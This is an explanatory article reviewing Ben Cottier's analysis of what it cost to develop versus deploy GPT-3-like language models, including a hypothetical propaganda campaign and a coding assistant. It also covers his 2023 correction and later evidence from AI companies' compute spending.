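# Ben Cottier on the cost of deploying and developing GPT-3-like models

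## What the post asked, and what it cost to develop a GPT-3-like model

*GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy...* is an essay by Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at Rethink Priorities, that compares the difficulty of using such models with the difficulty of building them. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2022 and on LessWrong in January 2023. It is the third of nine posts in Rethink Priorities' sequence *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which is about how language models spread from one organisation to another. Cottier later moved to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

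Cottier argued that by 2022 many people could get access to a model roughly like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI made public in May 2020. He also argued that running such a model, even at a very large scale, cost less than developing it, and that people working on AI governance should therefore focus on who can develop models rather than who can run them. In February 2023 he withdrew the claim about cost for the largest commercial deployments, but kept the advice.

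Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to learn how AI that is much more powerful might one day spread. He thought the spread of results could increase the number of serious competitors and bring such AI sooner, because the leading developer can draw on what others publish. The research took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022, and included interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He warned that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, so the dollar figures below are best read as informed guesses.

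### Terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Inference means passing input through a trained model to get output, and deployment means running the model for some purpose, at any scale.

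Development covers everything needed to produce a trained model, including experiments and failed attempts, so it costs more than the final training run, the single run that produces the released model. Compute is the computing work, or hardware time, used in training and inference. Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of models, data, code and methods from one actor to others, whether by publication, replication, theft or other means.

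Cottier defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense text-prediction model trained with at least 1E+23 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 23 zeros), on enough data to roughly follow known scaling laws. In a dense model, the whole network works on every input. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. GPT-3 itself took about 3.1E+23 operations to train. The definition doesn't measure quality directly, so Cottier used training compute as a stand-in, partly because developers try not to waste compute and partly because different labs report different test results.

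### Who could get a model in 2022

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights. Users accessed the model through an API, which let them send it queries while OpenAI hosted and controlled it. They could fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), but only in the ways OpenAI offered. OpenAI also reviewed their applications and capped their usage. Several organisations had spent millions of dollars to make similar models more widely available, and Cottier inferred from this that there was demand for less restricted access.

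Meta's AI research lab announced one of these, OPT-175B, in May 2022 as a replication of GPT-3. Researchers could apply for the weights on a form that asked for their affiliation, intended use and earlier publications. Cottier estimated that 1,000 people were eligible, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 200 and 3,000 (a 90% confidence interval, or CI). The restriction was weak, because any approved researcher could have passed the files on, and he was only 60% confident that nobody had yet posted them publicly.

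BLOOM followed in July 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that the company Hugging Face helped to start, developed the 176-billion-parameter model. Two French state research agencies supplied €3 million for the compute, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a later post in the sequence. Anyone with a decent internet connection and 329 GB of storage could download the weights without needing approval.

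Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu.AI made GLM-130B public in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. He was inconsistent about its availability, describing the weights as open to anyone in one part of the Rethink Priorities summary and as subject to approval in another.

Cottier judged OPT-175B and BLOOM each to be about two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3. The figure for OPT-175B is an average over 14 benchmarks, or standard tests. He inferred the figure for BLOOM from a set of tasks that BigScience had run on OPT-175B and BLOOM. Both averaged about 47%, so he assumed that BLOOM trailed GPT-3 by a similar margin. He counted a replication as successful if it came within two points of the original, a threshold that he called somewhat arbitrary and that OPT-175B barely met.

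Cottier revised that assessment about a month later, in January 2023. Commenters had reported that OPT-175B was notably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks, and he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely to be significantly less capable overall. In a comment, he wrote that if he were starting again he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3 after 2020, so OPT-175B might have disappointed people because they compared it with a newer version. Cottier looked into this and thought it explained little, since the main accuracy comparisons in Meta's paper seemed to use the 2020 results.

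"GPT-3-like" therefore describes a model's design and training effort, and is a poor guide to its ability. BLOOM still meets the definition, and the estimates of what it costs to run still hold because they depend on the number of parameters and the basic architecture. But downloading BLOOM in 2022 did not necessarily give someone GPT-3's abilities, and a thousand words from BLOOM were probably worth less than a thousand from GPT-3.

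### What development cost

Cottier had two real projects to estimate from. The dollar figures are for compute alone, with 90% CIs in brackets.

| Project | Final training run | All compute for the project | Core team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $49M ($15M–$130M) | 25 people |
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) | 11 people |
| A GPT-3 replica from scratch (the post's yardstick) | – | $13M ($4M–$36M) | – |

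To get from the final run to the whole project, Cottier multiplied by three (90% CI 2 to 5). The basis is thin: his own intuition and one researcher at an industry lab. That researcher thought preliminary work would take at least as much compute as the final run, and would not have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning from scratch. Cottier leaned towards the low end because OpenAI and Meta were experienced developers. There was a counterexample in EleutherAI, an independent research collective, which spent only a third of its compute on preliminary work for its 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B. Stella Biderman, one of the leading contributors, told him that the team had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky". (Three times $12 million is $36 million, not $49 million. Cottier multiplied whole ranges rather than best guesses, and the long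 upper tails presumably pull the average up.)

The $13 million figure deserves more scrutiny than the others because Cottier compares the cost of large deployments with it. It appears to describe a hypothetical average replicator, as it matches neither real project. Cottier estimated that this replicator's final training run would cost $2.6 million (90% CI $1.4M to $5.3M), but put the estimate in an appendix to the next post in the sequence because he thought the actual cases were more useful. Getting from $2.6 million to $13 million requires multiplying by five rather than three, which would be reasonable for a less practised team. His staff figures suggest a similar total. He put salaries for the average project at $1.7 million and compute at 87% of the combined cost, which implies about $11 million for compute.

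Using Meta's $6 million as the development cost would make any given deployment look about twice as expensive relative to development as it does in the post, while using OpenAI's $49 million would make it look about a quarter as expensive.

Leaving out salaries was defensible for models of this generation, but would be less so for later ones. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that AI chips and staff were the most significant expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini.

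A team's skill also affects its compute cost. Cottier estimated the total by multiplying the operations in the final run by the rental price per operation, applying any discount for owning the hardware or renting it long-term, multiplying by a factor for preliminary work, and dividing by utilization, the share of the hardware's peak speed that a team actually achieves. GPT-3's 3.14E+23 operations would cost about $0.8 million at Google Cloud's price for NVIDIA's A100 chip with perfect utilization. A top lab that owns its hardware (which he assumed costs 30% of the rental price), reaches 50% utilization and needs a preliminary-work multiplier of only two would pay about $1 million. A team that rents for a year at a 37% discount, reaches 30% utilization and needs a multiplier of five would pay about $8.6 million.

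Cottier concluded, in round numbers, that $2 million would have been enough only for the leading labs to develop a GPT-3-like model. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right, and acknowledged that utilization does not rise neatly with experience.

### Why the cost fell

Cottier estimates that the final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years. Most of the saving came from better hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 chips, which peak at 125 trillion operations a second, while Meta used A100s, which peak at 312 trillion and have more than twice the memory. Google Cloud charged similar prices for the two chips in 2022. Reported utilization also rose, from 21% for GPT-3 to 47% for OPT-175B, although Cottier was unsure whether the labs measured it in the same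 way. Taken at face value, the gains in speed and utilization together would cut the cost by a factor of between five and six.

Free software probably reduced the skill needed to develop a GPT-3-like model more than it reduced the cost. Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA first published in 2019, is code that helps developers split the training of a large model across many chips. Meta, BigScience, EleutherAI and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs all built on it. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier wrote that Megatron-LM probably saved some time and money by making training more efficient, but that most of the compute cost remained. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that Megatron-LM was frustrating to use and extend, but "really fast".

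The falling costs described above are for matching a fixed target. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% CI 2.0 to 2.9).

### A smaller model trained on more text

By the time the post came out there was a cheaper recipe than copying GPT-3's design. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind published new scaling laws, which implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The fitted formula is

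L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the predicted loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third is the penalty for too little text.

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss is about 2.00, including penalties of about 0.06 for size and 0.25 for data. Most of the avoidable error therefore comes from the shortage of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer can train a smaller model on more tokens without using more compute. Cottier looked for the smallest amount of compute that would still reach GPT-3's predicted loss, and found that it took about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. The penalties are then about 0.14 for size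 and 0.17 for data, and training takes 1.05E+23 operations, a third of GPT-3's total and only just enough to count as GPT-3-like.

He estimated that final run's cost at $0.29 million (90% CI $0.12M to $0.78M) on hardware the developer owns, or $0.96 million (90% CI $0.38M to $2.6M) on rented hardware with no discount. His usual multiplier of three puts the whole project at roughly $0.9 million to $2.9 million, well below the $13 million yardstick.

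Cottier was less confident in this estimate than in the others because he had spent less time on it. A model with the same loss as GPT-3 might not match it on particular tasks, and a developer would have had to collect about four times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Still, there was some evidence that the approach worked. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which followed the new scaling laws, clearly beat the lab's earlier model Gopher using the same compute, and a 20-billion-parameter model called AlexaTM outscored GPT-3 on two benchmarks. Cottier guessed that the lower cost would lead to about 100 more developers of GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were not a constraint, and reduced his guess to 20 to account for that constraint.

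The smaller model would also have been much cheaper to run. Inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 15-billion-parameter model needs about a twelfth of what BLOOM needs for the same amount of text. With this recipe, the cost of deployment falls further than the cost of development, which strengthens Cottier's claim that GPT-3-like models are much easier to deploy than to develop. His deployment estimates don't include this saving, since they assume a model of BLOOM's or GPT-3's full size.

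## Running BLOOM: one copy for a day, and enough text for 1% of Twitter

### One copy on one server

BLOOM was too large for any single chip of the time, so Cottier assumed that a user would rent a server with eight 80 GB A100 chips from the cloud provider Lambda for $10 an hour. He estimated that the server could generate 200 million tokens a day, or about 150 million English words. That would cost $240, or $1.20 per million tokens. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3, so the same amount of text would have cost $4,000 through its API.

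Only heavy users would have saved money. Lambda's price required a commitment of at least three months, or about $21,600, and the server cost the same whether or not it was busy. The API would have been cheaper for anyone who needed fewer than 12 million tokens (nine million words) a day, which is 6% of the server's estimated capacity.

Cottier calculated the 200 million figure from a typical utilization rate, without running the model. The speed tests in Hugging Face's *Incredibly Fast BLOOM Inference with DeepSpeed and Accelerate* used the same kind of server, so they can be used to check his figure. The costs below are based on his $240 a day and the speeds Hugging Face measured.

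| Method | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier's estimate | 200 million | $1.20 |
| DeepSpeed, 128 texts at once | 125 million | $1.92 |
| Accelerate, 32 texts at once | 7.9 million | $30 |
| DeepSpeed, one text at a time | 2 million | $122 |
| GPT-3 through OpenAI's API | – | $20 |

The differences come mostly from batching, which means processing many texts at once. The chips must read all of the model's weights to produce a token, but producing one for each of 128 texts takes only about twice as long as producing one for a single text. Software also matters. Accelerate, Hugging Face's simpler tool, passes the work from one chip to the next, so seven of the eight are idle at any moment, while Microsoft's DeepSpeed splits each step across all eight.

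With the best method, Cottier was too optimistic by a factor of about 1.6, but running BLOOM still cost a tenth as much as using the API. With Accelerate, it cost more than the API. Hugging Face also used prompts of only a few tokens, and longer prompts would have cost more.

Cottier expected most people to use an API anyway, because the host handles setup and maintenance. He also thought that once a model's weights were public, somebody would build a convenient API for it. This had already happened with BLOOM, which he could query immediately after creating a Hugging Face account with just an email address.

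Cottier thought someone might still run a model independently if it had no API, as with DeepMind's Chinchilla, or if the API didn't meet their needs. For example, a startup might want to build its own ability to train and deploy models, and a malicious user might not want the host to see what they were doing. He guessed that between 10 and 1,000 people had learned to run BLOOM independently and used it for something.

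### How many people could have done it

The number who could have done so if they tried was larger. Cottier put it at 5,000, with a 90% CI of 100 to 45,000. As a minimum, he had in mind one computer science graduate from the top 1%, who had passed a course on natural language processing with deep learning and could spend three months on the task full-time. He calculated the number of such people as follows:

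2 million US graduates ÷ 335 million Americans × 8 billion people × 1% × 1% ≈ 5,000

The first part's figure of 48 million computer science graduates worldwide comes from assuming that every country has as many per head as the United States. That rate is probably much too high for other countries, which account for all but 200 of the 5,000. If their rate were a quarter of the US rate, the total would be about 1,300.

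By contrast, the two 1% figures are probably too low. The first is the cut-off for ability, which Cottier chose because it seemed intuitively plausible. The second is his guess that a tenth of these top graduates had studied machine learning and a tenth of those had retained enough of it. Raising either figure to 10% gives about 50,000 people, which he considered barely plausible. The formula also leaves out everyone without a computer science degree. Cottier was confident only that high-percentile computer science graduates made up more than 20% of the people who could actually do it.

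He set his bounds largely without the formula. For the lower bound, he rounded up to 100 from the 73 infrastructure engineers he had counted in his case studies of GPT-3-like models. For the upper bound, he took the 15,000 downloads that Hugging Face reported for BLOOM in the month to October 10, 2022, and multiplied by three to cover the months since its release. But the number of people able to run BLOOM could exceed the number of downloads, because plenty of capable engineers would have had no reason to download it. One person can also download a model several times.

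Readers thought the estimate was too low. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had run Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, in about five hours for about $10. Cottier had allowed three months, roughly a hundred times as long. The commenter added that far fewer people would both want to run such a model and feel capable of it.

On LessWrong, another reader asked why BLOOM should be harder to use than other open-source software. Cottier replied that setting up several chips was probably the hardest part, but that he hadn't tried it and might have underestimated how straightforward it was. His estimate was higher in an earlier draft, but he lowered it after an objection from someone who worked at an AI lab but was not a machine learning practitioner, without thinking carefully about whether the objection was right.

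The software available in 2022 supports the commenters. Hugging Face published scripts that start BLOOM with a single command, including the fast DeepSpeed version. Microsoft's DeepSpeed (2022) team released a free library that could deploy the model with a few lines of code, and reported that it cut the cost of generating text more than tenfold compared with the standard open-source code, or more than 40-fold on Microsoft's own cloud. A competent programmer could therefore get most of the available savings without knowing how to optimize the model. If 5,000 is too low, though, a higher figure would strengthen Cottier's case, since he was arguing that access was already easy.

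Money was a tighter limit for individuals. A year on the server would cost nearly $90,000, which is a small sum for a company or government agency, but Cottier thought only tens to hundreds of individuals could afford it. The Galactica user disagreed here too, pointing out that many software engineers earn $190,000 or more after tax.

### Enough text for 1% of Twitter

Cottier's first large-scale case is an automated propaganda campaign that produces as much text as 1% of all tweets. He estimated that people posted 670 million tweets a day, so the campaign would need 6.7 million. Generating them with BLOOM on rented servers would cost $450 a day (90% CI $240 to $720), or $160,000 a year (90% CI $88,000 to $260,000). GPT-3 would cost $1.9 million a year through the API, if OpenAI allowed it.

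The $160,000 campaign would cost a little over 1% of the $13 million Cottier estimates for developing a GPT-3 replica. Even at the top of his range for the campaign and the bottom of his range for development ($4 million), development would cost 15 times as much.

Other researchers had estimated a far higher figure. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how propagandists could use GPT-3. They estimated that producing as much text as 1% of Twitter would take hundreds of copies of the model and cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

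Cottier took Buchanan and colleagues' estimate as roughly $10 million, about 60 times his own, and attributed most of the gap to hardware. They seemed to have assumed the older V100 chips and a number format that doubles the memory the model needs. Factors of three for the chips' speed, two for their memory and two for the number format multiply to 12, which leaves a factor of five unexplained. They also appeared to assume that the propagandist would buy the hardware rather than rent it.

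Lohn and Musser, two of Buchanan's co-authors, showed their arithmetic in *Disinformation at Scale* at the Black Hat security conference that year, and it suggests a different explanation. They assumed 850 million tweets a day and 30 tokens per tweet. At 50 milliseconds per token, generating 1% of that volume would keep about 150 copies of GPT-3 running around the clock. The chips for each copy would cost about $50 an hour, for a total of $65 million a year, or 400 times Cottier's figure.

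Cottier's estimate is better supported than his explanation of why it is so much lower than Lohn and Musser's. Both calculations assume 255 million tokens a day, judging in Cottier's case by what he says the text would cost through the API. The hourly price of the hardware accounts for a factor of five, and speed accounts for nearly all the rest. The figure of 50 milliseconds per token is about what Hugging Face measured for BLOOM when it wrote one text at a time, even on the newer chips. Lohn and Musser seem to have priced the campaign as if each copy of the model would finish one tweet before starting the next, but someone who wants millions of tweets would generate them in large batches. Redoing their calculation with Hugging Face's best speed and Cottier's $10 an hour gives about $180,000 a year, well within his range.

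Lohn may have made the same assumption when he told SC Media that a billion tweets could cost tens of millions of dollars and perhaps as much as $100 million. At Cottier's price, they would cost about $65,000.

### What a campaign needs besides text

Cottier's scenario amounts to about 2.4 billion posts a year, far more than any campaign Twitter has exposed. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) examines the data Twitter released on state-linked accounts between 2018 and 2021. Accounts linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia posted the most, about 17 million times each. Musser considers these totals a major undercount, but Cottier's imaginary campaign would pass either total in three days. Generating 17 million posts at Cottier's price would cost about $1,100, so the compute is close to free for a campaign of any known size.

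Cottier thought the Twitter scenario would take five software developers and five machine learning engineers about three months, at a cost of $250,000. That is more than the compute would cost, and it doesn't include anyone to decide what the posts should say or to check them.

Musser modelled the checking. From reports on Russian operations he took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which works out at about $0.44 on average for a post written by hand. He then supposed that a model drafts each post and a person approves or rejects it. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

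(w / (αL) + c) / p < w / L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can review drafts than write posts, c is the compute cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Because c is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly that α must exceed 1/p. Musser let α range from 2 to 10 and found that a model starts to save money, on average, when a quarter of its drafts are usable (95% CI 12% to 51%). If three quarters are usable, the cost per post falls by about two thirds, and a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $3 million.

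Human review would not be feasible at the scale Cottier imagined. After Musser's saving, each post would still cost roughly $0.14, or about $350 million a year for 2.4 billion posts. At the midpoints of his ranges, the work would require more than 12,000 people, each reviewing for eight hours every day. In the $160,000 campaign, therefore, nobody reads the posts before they go out. Musser thinks this could work if the aim is only to distract people, since the quality of each post then hardly matters, but he expects most campaigns to keep a human in the loop.

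It is unclear how well posts would work if nobody reviewed them first. CSET found that GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a set theme with little human help. In its survey, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages, but people had picked those messages from GPT-3's output. Cottier acknowledged that he had glossed over BLOOM's ability here, and that a weaker model would mean worse messages or more work for the operators.

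Lohn and Musser calculated that producing 1% of Twitter's posts would also take 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, and platforms can remove the accounts. This is why Buchanan and colleagues advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to identify machine-written text.

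An early case supports that advice. Researchers found a network of Twitter accounts, named fox8, that promoted three supposed news sites and probably used ChatGPT to write its posts. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's detector classified the tweets as human-written, and another tool, GPTZero, also missed them. The accounts' behaviour was more revealing, because their posts, replies and shares all followed a single statistical pattern.

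ChatGPT is also a hosted service, so fox8 fits Cottier's forecast that most users would rely on someone else's copy of a model. Musser's figures suggest that a large and careful operation would run its own model instead. He estimated that if the host caught one output in a thousand, spending $600 to fine-tune an open model would be cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only above about 410 million posts. Cottier's scenario is over that threshold, but the campaigns in Twitter's data are far below it, so their operators would do better to use a model that someone else had developed.

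### What the same ability costs now

Running a model of a given ability has become much cheaper since 2022. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

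The rate varies considerably with the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to between 10-fold and 1,000-fold across several levels of performance. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, since AI companies may be selling at a loss.

A rate of 13-fold a year is probably too fast for an ability as old as GPT-3's. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the API price would have fallen from $20 per million tokens to about 4 cents in the four years since Cottier's post. A year of text equal to 1% of Twitter would then cost about $4,000 instead of $1.9 million. This is a rough illustration, because the decline may have slowed further and the benchmarks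 don't test tweet writing.

The hardware requirement has shrunk as well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Those models were already far better than GPT-3, so someone who wants GPT-3's level of ability no longer needs a server with eight data-centre chips or a three-month rental, and can run a better model at home.

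## Serving a million programmers, and the author's correction

Cottier's second large-scale case is a commercial coding assistant that uses a hypothetical model of GPT-3's size to make a million software developers 1% to 10% more productive. He estimated the compute would cost $2 million a year (90% CI $260,000 to $8.4 million), or $2 per programmer. Labour would add $500,000, for 15 software developers and five machine learning engineers working for about three months at $100,000 a year each.

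He assumed that a model could raise productivity this much, arguing that programmers would not keep using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, unless it made them at least 1% more productive. The team size was also an intuitive guess. He later searched LinkedIn for engineers working on GitHub Copilot, the code-suggestion tool that ran on Codex, and found 12. He thought the search had probably missed some people, and kept his estimate of 20.

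### What coding assistants cost to serve

Two dollars a year buys only about 1.7 million tokens, or 6,700 per working day, at the $1.20 per million that Cottier estimated for BLOOM. An assistant also has to read the surrounding code before each suggestion. If it read 1,000 tokens each time, and reading cost a fifth as much as writing, the day's allowance would run out after about 30 suggestions.

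Copilot cost far more than that. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, charged individuals $10 a month and lost an average of more than $20 a month on each user early that year. Some users cost it as much as $80 a month. The average loss implies a cost of more than $360 a year per user, at least 180 times Cottier's figure. The numbers came from one unnamed person and may include more than compute, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

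Cottier's figure of a million users was reasonable for Copilot. The model he assumed, GPT-3, was if anything too large, since it has 175 billion parameters and he put Codex at 20 billion. But he underestimated the compute per user, probably in part because an assistant that makes suggestions as people type sends many requests and so uses more tokens. Each token may also have cost more to generate than he assumed. Batching made BLOOM cheap to run, but programmers want suggestions almost immediately, so the host can't wait to collect a large batch of requests.

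Coding agents use even more tokens. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes on a whole task and calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, notes that a customer's spending can therefore grow without adding users. It lists individual Claude subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month and Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same per token for GPT-3 in 2022. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply since then, but programmers have moved to better models and use them for longer.

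Those are prices, and the cost of serving a subscriber is harder to find, but Anthropic's IPO filing allows an estimate. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. Revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion, so serving customers cost at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, a $20-a-month subscription would cost up to $44 a year to serve and a $200-a-month subscription up to $440. The estimate is rough because subscriptions cover more than coding and a heavy user may cost much more than the average.

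### From two scenarios to 20%

Cottier wanted a single cost estimate for the "largest viable deployment", meaning the highest-volume use of a model that some actor could already carry out and would find worth the cost. He combined the coding assistant with the $160,000 Twitter campaign and got $1.3 million (90% CI $230,000 to $5.2 million). That was 12% (90% CI 1.3% to 56%) of the $13 million figure for developing a GPT-3 replica. After looking at other evidence, he raised the share to 20% (90% CI 10% to 68%), or $2.6 million.

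The combined figure can't be right for the largest deployment, since it is lower than the cost of the coding assistant alone. It is close to the average of the two cases, but the largest deployment is by definition the larger of the two. Starting from the coding assistant would have given 15%. Even that should have been a minimum, because a company could have spent far more on each programmer, or served many more of them, and still found it worthwhile. By Cottier's own salary figure, a 1% gain in productivity is worth about $1,000 per programmer per year, 500 times his estimate of the compute cost.

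His other evidence was two sources from 2019 that put inference at 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning applications. He gave them little weight because neither explained its figure clearly and both seemed to have an incentive to give a high one. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but taken literally, their figures imply that deployment costs four to nine times as much as development. A simple weighted average of 12% and 400%, the low end of that range, comes to 20% only if the 400% gets a weight of 2%. His final range also left at most a 5% chance that deployment would cost more than 68% as much as development.

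The comparison also sets one year of deployment against the whole cost of development. GPT-3 was already more than two years old when the post came out. With the other assumptions unchanged, running the coding assistant for three years would cost $6 million, nearly half the development cost.

The choice of which model's development cost to compare against matters less. The same $2.6 million is 43% of OPT-175B's development cost and 5% of GPT-3's, so deployment is cheaper in every case. The result would reverse only if the deployment were much larger than Cottier had imagined.

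### The correction of February 2023

On 25 February 2023, Cottier added a note to the top of the post and explained it in a comment. He now thought that for the largest and most commercially successful language models, deployment used much more compute in total than development. He wrote that his cost estimates for the specific scenarios might still be fairly accurate, but that he had "greatly underestimated the largest scale of deployment". He did not rework the estimates, and he kept his advice to focus on development because he had other reasons for it.

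Three sources had changed his mind. Researchers at Facebook reported that the company divided the power capacity of its AI infrastructure roughly 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and inference. Researchers at Google found that in each of three years, inference used about three fifths of the company's machine learning energy, and training, including research and testing, used the rest. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that running ChatGPT cost more every week than training it had.

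The Facebook and Google figures cover all machine learning, including systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those systems run constantly for billions of users, so they are a poor guide to language models. The figures also give limited support to the words "much larger". Google's ratio of inference to everything else is only 1.5 to 1. Facebook's is 2.3 to 1 overall, but for the most carbon-intensive of its six main models, inference took 40% of the energy, less than data processing, experimentation and training together. (Energy is not quite the same as compute, though Cottier doubted that this changed the ratio much.)

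That leaves SemiAnalysis as the only source about a language model. It estimated that ChatGPT's hardware cost about $700,000 a day to run, or nearly $5 million a week. By Cottier's figures, that spending would pass the cost of GPT-3's final training run after about two and a half weeks and the cost of the whole project after ten. "Weekly" therefore looks exaggerated, but a year at that rate would cost about $250 million, five times the cost of developing GPT-3 and roughly 100 times his estimate for the largest viable deployment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, shortly before his post appeared, and it had far more users than any of his scenarios assumed.

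### What the companies spent

Better evidence has appeared since. Epoch AI compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock market listing documents. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and figures from the Anthropic filing. R&D compute here means all spending on compute for experiments, generating data and training.

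| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5B | $1.8B |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8B | about $8B |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1B | $2.7B |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9B | under $3B |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142M | $38M |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183M | $9M |

R&D is larger in every row but one, where the two are about equal. The figures for OpenAI in 2025 combine a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with the finding in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two uses.

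Some of these numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how the company had spread its research costs over several years, so it doubled a reported $1 billion. Without the doubling, R&D would still be more than twice inference. More seriously, the $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thought this might be less than OpenAI's own inference bill. Even if it were equal, the total would be $3.6 billion, still below $5 billion. Anthropic's inference cost for 2025 is derived from a reported profit margin, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative.

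Whether these accounts contradict the correction depends largely on what counts as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took only about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Inference therefore cost nearly four times as much as the final runs, but little more than a third as much as all R&D. Someone who counts only the final runs as training will conclude that deployment costs more than training.

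Even the comparison with final training runs varies by company. Denain and Wu put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, or about $32 million and $27 million over a year. MiniMax spent slightly more on inference in nine months than on final runs in a year. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference in six months, so its inference probably cost less than its final runs. Its models had few users relative to what it spent developing them, and Cottier had limited his correction to the most commercially successful models.

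Another difference is that Cottier's claim was about the cost of developing and then deploying a particular model, whereas company accounts show a year's spending on inference alongside R&D spending that is largely for future models. When spending grows several-fold a year, developing the next model can cost more than running the current one, even if each model eventually costs more to run than it did to develop.

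Comparing inference spending in 2025 with total compute spending in 2024 gives a result much closer to Cottier's correction. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference in 2025, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on all compute in 2024. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, more than its entire 2024 cloud bill, which Epoch AI puts at $2.5 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the companies developed some of the models they served in 2025 that same year. But it suggests that a successful model can cost more to deploy than to develop, though "much larger" is still too strong for these two companies.

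For 2026 the evidence is mostly about Anthropic, where R&D was still clearly the larger cost in the first half of the year. Compute and infrastructure costs then jumped to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined, according to Sacra. According to the November amendment to Anthropic's filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, $5.0 billion of this came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones.

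The total for the quarter covers both inference and R&D, so it doesn't show which was larger. Inference would have overtaken R&D if all the short-term compute was used to serve customers, but R&D would still have been well ahead if the proportions from the first half held. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that figure also covers both.

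### Paying for deployment out of revenue

Cottier argued in the original post that deployment costs in the billions are not necessarily a barrier, because a company could start with a small but profitable deployment and use the revenue to fund progressively larger ones. Investors could speed this up by backing a promising product. His example was AI21 Labs, which reportedly raised $64 million in July 2022, almost doubling its total capital.

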